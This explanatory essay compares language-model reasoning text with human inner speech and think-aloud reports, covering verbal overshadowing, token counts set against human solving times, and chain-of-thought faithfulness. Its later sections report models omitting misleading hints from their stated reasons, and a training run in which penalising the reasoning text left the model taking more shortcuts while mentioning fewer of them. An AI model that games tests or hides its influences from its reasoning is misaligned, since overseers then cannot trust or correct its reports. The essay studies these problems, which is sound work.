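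They also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. They drew 50 of the earlier results at random 100,000 times, and no draw had a larger average drop than their own 50. This is good evidence that reasoning was unusually harmful on these tasks, but it overstates how well the two conditions work. The 50 results come from only six tasks, so they are not independent. They also include three drops of 23 to 39 points for Llama 3.1 70B on the apartment task, where the model often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

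### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of all six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence concerns learning a pattern from examples in the prompt, as the grammar task requires. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng et al., 2025) found that written reasoning did worse than immediate answers on such problems, and that models trained to reason at length did not fully overcome this. The paper's explanation is that the model infers the pattern poorly when it spells it out, while its wordless processing partly compensates. This resembles the cause proposed for the harm in human grammar learning. The finding suggests that the harm is not just a weakness of models from 2024, but it does not show how current models would do with faces or vehicles.

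*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The hardest of its three tests, HiToM, has questions about beliefs up to four levels deep, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the ball is. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. On the two easier tests, reasoning effort made almost no difference.

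This symptom resembles the one in the grammar task, but the cause is probably different. One small Qwen model scored 0.481 on HiToM with its usual amount of reasoning, 0.558 with none, and 0.706 when it was stopped after 1,500 tokens and made to answer. DeepSeek-V3, which does not normally reason before answering, also improved, from 0.665 to 0.723, when asked to think step by step. A moderate amount of written reasoning therefore helped, while in the vehicle task even short reasoning did harm. The first condition is also not met, because there is no finding here that verbal thinking makes people worse at these questions.

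Part of the drop may come from a limit on output length. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed this. At four or five characters per token, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the length of the responses in which DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated. Some of these responses may have been cut off before the model gave its answer. Ending the reasoning early and forcing an answer would fix this problem too, so we can't tell from the Qwen model's improvement whether the extra thinking had caused its errors.

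The multiple-choice format also caused errors. When the researchers removed the options, some reasoning models did much better on HiToM. They had often used their reasoning to look for the most likely option instead of working out who believed what.

### Common sense and second thoughts

When asked whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, models often recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collected 100 questions with traps like this one, in 20 categories, and tested two models with and without their reasoning mode. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

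Reasoning lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about simple physics, and Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on questions that depend on exactly what a phrase refers to. Tang suggests that the models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer as they reasoned. But these figures come from very few answers. Each category has five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs per question, the percentages and the stated total of 300 answers per model imply three. With three runs, a drop of 26.7 points is four answers out of 15, which could come from just two questions.

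The questions are meant to be easy for people, but Tang made no formal comparison with people, and the study doesn't show that thinking in words makes people worse at them. A person who reconsiders a right answer and changes it has a similar problem, but that problem doesn't depend on language. A chess player could doubt a good move and change it without describing the move in words.

### When long reasoning goes wrong

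In many tests, a model's accuracy first rises and then falls as its reasoning gets longer. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning models also write far too much on trivial problems, and sometimes discard a correct answer they were given and start thinking again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations for the fall in accuracy. Errors may build up from step to step, at a rate that depends on how hard each step is, or the text may become too long for the model to attend to the right parts of it.

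The arithmetic of accumulating errors is simple. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the errors are independent and the model corrects none of them, the chance that all the steps are right is

p<sup>n</sup>

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that every step is correct is 82% for 20 steps but 13% for 200. Models correct some of their mistakes, and dividing a problem into more steps can make each one easier, so accuracy can rise with the number of steps before it falls. Errors accumulate in the same way when a person adds a long column of figures in their head, whether or not they put the figures into words.

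Neither explanation has much to do with verbal overshadowing, where one short description can do harm. If errors accumulate, or if attention has to cover too much text, shortening the reasoning should help, as it did in the theory-of-mind test. But if words draw attention to the wrong thing, a short explanation can do as much harm as a long one, and the remedy is to change what the model reasons about, as the licence-plate instruction did.

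## Whether token counts track human thinking time

People take longer to solve harder problems, and reasoning models write more tokens to solve them. If the same problems are hard for both, the length of a model's reasoning should predict how long people need. Since 2025, several researchers have tested this by giving both the same problems.

Researchers count a model's tokens instead of timing it because its running time depends more on the hardware than on how much work it does on a problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. For each problem, they compare the token count with the average time people took. They usually take logarithms of both, so that going from 10 to 20 seconds counts as much as going from 50 to 100. The correlation r is 1 if the two rise together along a straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated.

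Longer questions take people longer to read, and they may also lead a model to write more. Researchers can remove this effect with a partial correlation:

r<sub>TH·L</sub> = (r<sub>TH</sub> − r<sub>TL</sub> r<sub>HL</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>TL</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − r<sub>HL</sub><sup>2</sup>))

In one of the experiments below, problem length and human time correlated at 0.67. If tokens correlated at 0.5 with human time and at 0.4 with length (both figures are invented), the partial correlation between tokens and human time, controlling for length, would be 0.34. Reading time could hardly explain this remaining correlation, so something else about the problems would probably be slowing people down and making the model write more. The obvious candidate is that the same problems are hard for both.

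### Sums, logic and coloured grids

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 generated more tokens on problems that took people longer to solve. The published version covers seven kinds of problem, including sums in digits and in words, syllogisms, and the ARC puzzles, where people work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the rule to a new grid. The correlation between token counts and human solving times averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem, and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. Five other open models gave similar results. De Varda told MIT News that when the models generate these tokens, it is "as if they were talking to themselves", though he thinks their actual computation is probably not in language.

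The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from only seven points, ranging from simple sums to grid puzzles, and almost any system would do more work on the puzzles. People also had to build their answers to the puzzles by editing the grid, which takes time even for someone who sees the rule at once. Correlations within one kind of problem are therefore a better test. Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 within the 400 grid puzzles for five reasoning models.

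Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the tokens might not reflect work the model needs to do. They shortened, lengthened or removed the reasoning of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. This result is plausible for easy problems, which a model can often solve in a few forward passes. In those cases, the token count measures how much the model writes, which may be far more than it needs.

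Training examples may also explain the match between token counts and human thinking times. Harder problems in those examples come with longer solutions, so a model may simply have learned to write more when a problem looks hard. An experiment cited in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) counts against this explanation. It involved models trained to imitate the output of other reasoning models, which had themselves learned from rewards for correct answers. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the original models but only 0.34 for the imitators. If copying long solutions were the main cause of the match, the imitators' correlation should have been closer to that of the originals.

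### Low, medium and high effort

In May 2026, Hu and Wang tested whether the match between token counts and human thinking time depends on the model's effort setting. They gave two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, six of the seven kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort. The sets ranged from 20 logic problems solved by 84 people to 168 sums solved by 60 people. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks, and across tasks they were 0.89 at every setting.

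Hu and Wang conclude that the match is a stable result of training. But by their own criterion, a constant correlation is uninformative if the effort setting doesn't change how much the models write, and it hardly did. For the sums, the models wrote about the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. Even a setting that worked might leave the correlation unchanged, because doubling the token count for every problem would add the same constant to every logarithm.

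Hu and Wang's comparisons of easier and harder sums are more informative. People generally take longer when a sum involves carrying, subtraction, a third number or two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also wrote more for the harder version. The three settings gave such similar counts that these comparisons are closer to 16 separate tests than 48. Hu and Wang also don't report controlling for length, and a sum with three numbers is longer than one with two. Vankov and colleagues had found similar token counts for one-digit and two-digit numbers, but they used only 12 sums.

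Carrying is the most interesting case because a sum can require it without making the question longer. It reliably slowed people when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern. But a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other do not establish that the effect of carrying differs between formats, either for people or for the model.

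### Choosing the better explanation

A model might write more about a hard type of syllogism because it recognises the form, even if the problem is no harder for it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore uses problems whose form reveals little about their difficulty. People read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The right answer is that his phone rang during a performance.

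In this September 2026 study, 120 people each solved 40 of the 160 problems. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with gpt-oss-120b the highest. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model asked to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher, so the match may not depend much on special training in reasoning.

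People's average times contain chance variation, so no model could predict them perfectly. Arthur estimates that the best model explained 35% of the variation not due to chance. A single model run also contains chance variation, and averaging many runs at the developers' recommended level of randomness raised the correlation for the smaller gpt-oss model from 0.41 to 0.55. Correlations from single runs may therefore understate how closely token counts track human thinking time.

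### Judging offensive posts

All of these problems have an official right answer, and developers reward models for finding such answers. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026; first version August 2025), Davidson tested a task with no official right answer. Each of 1,854 people judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged the same pairs.

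Davidson set the difficulty of each choice between two posts in advance. The choice is easy when only one post contains a racist slur, but when both contain the same slur, people have to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. The posts were all similar in length, and Davidson controlled for the small differences in input length for some models.

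How strongly token counts and human times correlate depends on how many decisions go into each average:

| How Davidson grouped the pairs | Groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible, given chance variation in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | – | 0.15–0.19 | – |
| By slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
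| By slurs only | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Averaging removes differences unrelated to the posts, such as those caused by a distracted participant. It doesn't create the match, because random groups of the same sizes gave correlations of only 0.14 to 0.19. A model's token count is thus a good guide to which kinds of decision people find slow, but a poor guide to how long one person will take over one pair.

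### Invented words

The match largely disappeared in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, October 2026), a study of invented Italian words. The study had two experiments, each with 60 Italian speakers and 50 items. In the first, people saw a real word, such as "alcolismo", and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones.

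Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini with two prompts, which gave eight correlations between token counts and human time. They ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only the highest was statistically significant (p = 0.046). If there were no true correlation and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the eight would be significant is still about one in three. Controlling for how closely the options resembled the target in their letter patterns made little difference.

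An experiment with 50 items would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only slightly more than half the time, so it could have missed a weak match. There may also be no match here, because people seem to judge invented words partly by groups of letters that occur in real words with related meanings, while models process tokens, which may cut across these groups. GPT-4o's tokenizer split "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending for small things, but it split "silargloipe" into four pieces that suggest no meaning. The two reasoning models' choices also matched individual people's choices only 49 to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the models may not have had access to whatever made an item hard for people.

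### Two ways to multiply

Even a perfect correlation would not show that people and models solve problems in the same way. One person might work out 3 × 4 by adding 4 + 4 + 4, while another draws a rectangle of squares and counts them. Both would probably take longer with larger numbers.

| Problem | Additions | Squares to count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 × 6 | 4 | 30 |
| 8 × 9 | 7 | 72 |
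| 12 × 13 | 11 | 156 |

Both people find the same problems hard, and the logarithms of the two columns correlate at more than 0.99, even though one person adds and the other only counts. They correlate because larger numbers make more work for either method.

Response times and token counts measure different things. A person's response time includes reading, moving a finger and all the wordless work between inner sentences, while a model's token count leaves out the work inside each forward pass. A person could spend most of ten seconds picturing a story while a model spends its tokens comparing the two answers line by line, and the stories that take the person longest could still be the ones that take the model the most tokens. De Varda and colleagues have accepted this limit in their replies to critics. They defend the match between times and token counts as a fact that needs explaining,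 but don't claim that people and models use the same procedure.

People and models both spent longer on the harder grid puzzles, but they differed when Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, probably in part because some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were about a quarter longer than their successful ones, and contained more words like "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang allowed for length. So people were more likely than models to stop when an attempt was going badly.

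The evidence for this difference is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang was mostly comparing different models rather than repeated attempts by one. The pattern was similar for everyday intuitive reasoning. In the relational problems, however, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, though each model made only five to eight errors on these problems.

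### Errors, interventions and steps

Similar procedures should fail on the same problems, and Arthur has evidence that people and models do. People were right 82.5% of the time on the stories DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. The share of models that solved a story correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. But each story has only one wrong answer, so a person and a model that both miss it must give the same wrong answer. People also split almost evenly on the stories R1 missed, which suggests that some of those stories are ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer. Problems with many possible wrong answers would be a stricter test, because different procedures would make the same mistake less often.

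Changing the problem can also separate procedures that otherwise look alike. Turning 3 × 12 into 12 × 3 raises the number of additions from 2 to 11, because the first person now adds up twelve threes, but there are still 36 squares to count. Davidson's experiment does this best among these studies, because he varied the slurs at random and both people and models slowed down on the close comparisons. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) also found that interference from words with similar meanings made both people and models worse at a word-analogy task. These matched effects show that the same feature causes difficulty for both. But many procedures would have trouble with two nearly equal options, so the matched effects rule out only some of the alternatives.

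As another intervention, Wang proposes randomly varying a model's token limit on the same problems and measuring how its accuracy changes. Researchers could also vary people's time limits on those problems. If tighter limits lowered accuracy most on the same problems for both people and the model, that would connect the extra tokens and the extra seconds to solving the problem, which a correlation between token counts and thinking times cannot do.

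The most direct evidence would be matching intermediate steps. In the multiplication example, one person passes through 4, 8 and 12 and the other through every number from 1 to 12, so a record of their steps would distinguish them. None of these studies compares people's steps with a model's. Davidson had raters code 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and they found that the reasoning mentioned the topic of the posts 95% of the time when the slurs were the same and 78% when they differed. He had no comparable record of what people considered, only of how long they took to click.

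## Whether the words report the thinking

Psychologists study what people are thinking by asking them to say their thoughts aloud as they work. The resulting record, called a think-aloud protocol, is the closest human equivalent of a model's reasoning text. Developers read that text to check whether a model is misbehaving, which only works if the text contains whatever led to the model's actions.

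### Saying thoughts aloud

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed that people can put into words the few items, perhaps four, that they are attending to in short-term memory, but cannot report anything they never attended to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might attend to the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and can report all of these. They can't report how they knew that seven fives are thirty-five, because long-term memory supplies that in one step. Practice makes more steps automatic, so an expert's report can be sketchier than a beginner's.

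If a thought is already in words, a person thinking aloud just says it. If it is an image, the person has to find words for it, which takes time but brings in little new information. But people asked for reasons may have to work out something they would otherwise never have considered. Ericsson and Simon therefore predicted that thinking aloud would at most slow people down, while explaining would change how they solve the problem.

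They reviewed experiments that fit both predictions. In a 1973 study by Karpf, people had to discover which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter in each pair. Those who thought aloud solved about as many problems as those who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who weren't asked for reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found the same improvement in people who stated their reasons silently, so the benefit came from thinking of reasons, whether or not people said them aloud.

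Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in a 2011 meta-analysis. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance on average. All of these procedures tended to make people slower.

In the largest single experiment, reported in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 640 people thought aloud while they tried to make 24 out of four numbers with basic arithmetic, and another 60 worked silently. On the same problems, the think-aloud group found a solution in 49% of trials and the silent group in 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud raised the average time from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds. It did not noticeably change which problems were hard. The two groups' success rates on individual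 problems correlated at 0.79, almost as highly as those of two halves of the think-aloud group (0.83).

Thinking aloud can leave performance unchanged even when the record omits most of the thinking. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings, nearly a fifth, because people had said nothing relevant to the task. Software had checked every 20 seconds whether they were talking enough and reminded them if they weren't. The silent participants provide no record of what went unsaid either, so these experiments are much stronger evidence that talking doesn't harm performance than that it reports all of the thinking.

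### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. One of their examples is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Many people then tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum, usually within a minute. When he asked how they had thought of this, they said it had just dawned on them, or it was the only thing left to try. Even when Maier pressed them, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

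In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them. Participants in their studies identified the real influences no more accurately than outside observers did, which supports this conclusion.

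People even explain choices they did not make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which compares human introspection with models' explanations, describes the best-known demonstration. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. People missed most of the swaps, and some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

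These experiments do not show that people invent everything they say about their thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests that people may combine real information about their thoughts with other material, and may be able to report information they used without knowing how they used it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings of it are wrong about what we should expect introspection to detect. A shopper could be right that a pair felt softer without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

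Ericsson and Simon gave a similar answer in 1980. They thought reports are inaccurate when researchers ask about something people never attended to, so people have to guess. Asking later makes this worse because the contents of short-term memory are gone, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to offer a theory. Wording also matters, because someone who answers "yes" when asked whether they used a certain subgoal may only be agreeing. If they mention the subgoal unprompted while working, they have probably used it.

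The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A protocol can accurately record what people had in mind without showing what caused them to think of it. If Maier's participants had been thinking aloud, they might well have said "a pendulum" when the idea came to them and still not mentioned the cord.

### Hints that move a model's answer

A model writes its reasoning tokens before its answer, much as people think aloud before giving theirs. Ericsson and Simon's main finding was that thinking aloud does not change people's performance, because most of the thinking would have happened anyway. This does not hold for a standard model. Each pass starts from the tokens written so far, so removing the reasoning tokens often changes the answer. Writing them is more like giving reasons for one's moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which produces material that later steps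 can use.

The reasoning text can still omit something that influenced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. They added a cue to the prompt, either by making (A) the correct choice in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations for answers the cues favoured, and only one mentioned the cue. For example, one model normally rated a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" as plausible. When the cue pointed to "implausible", its explanation was that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf.

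The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the study as a test of the simple view that the question shapes the reasoning text and only the text shapes the answer. The results count against that view. The remark about golf looks like the plausible reasons Nisbett and Wilson described, and may partly share their cause. People draw on general beliefs about why someone would make a choice, and models have learned from text in which people justify their choices this way. But a shopper's explanation comes too late to affect which stockings they picked, while the model's remark about golf helps to produce the answer "implausible" once it is in the text, even though it poorly explains why the model began to favour that answer.

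### How often models mention the hint

Reasoning models mention such influences more often than the models of 2023, though far from always. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers asked questions with and without a hint and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the hint was presented as information obtained without permission, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

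*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from reasoning models with openly available weights. It recorded separately whether the hint came up in the reasoning and in the answer that followed:

| Reasoning text | Final answer | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits the hint | 55.4% |
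| Omits the hint | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Omits the hint | Omits the hint | 11.8% |

The hint thus appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts, against 25% and 39% in Anthropic's test. But the study tested different models and searched for keywords, so a model could count as mentioning a hint without saying that it had relied on it. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that models became that much more likely to disclose their use of hints in a year. *Lie to Me* (2026) also used keywords and found almost the same gap between reasoning (about 87.5%) and answers (28.6%). It describes the method as coarser than having another model judge the text.

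Rates also depend on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me*, models from every family tested acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. Nisbett and Wilson described something similar in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present but insist that the others made no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where in the input a cue appears and how the model receives it. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without a description of the test.

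The gap between reasoning and answers is easier to interpret, because the same search covered both. If mentions in the two places were independent, about 4.0% of cases would mention the hint only in the answer, eight times the observed share. The reasoning text is the better place to look for an influence, just as people's reports during a task are generally better than their explanations afterwards.

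The cause must be different, however, because people explain their thinking badly partly because they forget it, while a model's whole reasoning, including any mention of the hint, is normally still in the input when it writes its answer. A more likely cause is that the model has learned in training what an answer for a user looks like, and such answers seldom include the source of a suggestion.

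### Incomplete and still informative

An account can leave something out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to Barez and colleagues, objects to calling a reasoning text unfaithful just because it fails to mention a hint. The paper argues that this standard assumes a model's internal computation can be told neatly as a step-by-step story. By the same standard, the protocol for 17 × 45 would be unfaithful because it does not explain how the person knew seven times five.

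The objection has merit, but the omission in the model's text is more misleading than the one in the protocol. A reader of the protocol can fill in seven times five without being misled about where 765 came from. But someone reading the text about Wayne Rooney would think that the model's knowledge of sport had determined the answer, and would expect the same answer without the cue.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) recommends treating reasoning text as a tool that models can use for memory and planning over many steps, rather than as a story about their reasoning. METR gave models clues to questions the models could not otherwise have answered. According to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had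 used it.

These clues differ from the earlier hints because a model can work out only so much between tokens. A remark that the user favours (A) can change the model's choice within one forward pass, so the model doesn't need to write about it. If a clue takes many dependent steps to use, the model has to write down intermediate results. METR's result is therefore reassuring about long calculations, but it is little evidence about simple influences, which can matter a great deal if they bias a decision about a person.

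Ericsson and Simon's account of human reports is similar. People can report intermediate results that they had to attend to, but they miss whatever happened automatically. What gets left out depends on attention in people and on the number of layers in a model, so knowing what one omits doesn't tell us what the other will. For example, a person may attend closely to a suggestion that a model processes in a single pass.

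### Asking models about their hidden states

Researchers have also asked models directly about their internal processes, which is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson did. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from them. It had learned its own method separately, through training that rewarded it for predicting the right number.

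*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes a more systematic test on 21 open models. Researchers used each model's probabilities to see which of two sentences it treated as more natural, and also asked it which one was grammatical. If models could introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The answers were often correct, but they did not match the model's own probabilities any better. The models seemed to answer from general knowledge of language, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained themselves from general knowledge of people.

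*Self-Interpretability* (2025) had a more positive result. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or holidays. The examples followed randomly generated preferences, such as weighting natural light more heavily than quiet, but never stated them. The models could then describe with some accuracy how much weight they gave each feature. Further training on such descriptions made the models' reports more accurate, including for choices they had not been trained on.

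People in Nisbett and Wilson's studies often got this kind of report wrong. But such reports concern lasting preferences, and a model could know how it generally weighs light against quiet without being able to trace the steps behind a particular choice.

Whether such reports count as introspection depends on the standard. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, the test is whether the state a model describes helped cause the description. A model that writes about how it composed a poem fails this test, because it could have written the same thing by imitating human poets. A model that correctly infers its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, passes in a minimal sense, but it does so by examining its own text, which another reader could also do. Under the stricter standard of the 21-model study, a model must know something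 about itself that a similar model could not have worked out.

A model may have information about its hidden states and still not report it. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested denied that a concept had been inserted, even though its intermediate layers had detected it. A wrong answer to a question about hidden states therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the information or hasn't learned to put it into words.

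### Rewards and penalties for the words

Reasoning text also differs from inner speech in that developers can change it through training. Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly push a model to hide anything, but it does little to encourage openness. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, training Claude on harder problems at first made it acknowledge hints more often, but the rates levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

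Training can also reward or penalize the text itself. Suppose a model sometimes writes that it will take a shortcut, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem, and then takes it. If training penalizes any mention of a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the reward alone does not distinguish between the two.

In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explained that a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had also applied to the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms the model used, fell by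 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how these figures fit together, imagine 1,000 shortcuts at the start and, with the 26% increase, 1,260 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 |

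On this rough estimate, the shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop must then mostly reflect the model writing less about each shortcut. A developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking while it was getting worse.

Google's report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever gave out the penalty. Talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the text probably caused the decline, though two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

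Other people's reactions shape human speech too. A child who gets scolded for saying something rude learns not to say it, and adults justify their decisions differently to a manager and to a friend. Ericsson and Simon noted that describing a thought to somebody else takes extra work because the speaker has to find words the listener will understand. In a later article on everyday thinking, they argued that researchers can reproduce many everyday skills outside their original "reactive social setting" and study them with think-aloud protocols. Experimenters try to reduce the influence of other people's reactions by telling participants to say whatever comes to mind and not to explain it.

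Inner speech is partly protected from this pressure because other people can reward or punish only what a person says or does. Vygotsky thought that inner speech grows out of conversation, so it may well keep habits that a child learned from other people's reactions. But someone who has learned not to mention a shortcut at work can still think it through silently in words. A standard model has no second, private text, so a penalty on its reasoning tokens changes both the record that developers read and the material from which the model computes its next step.
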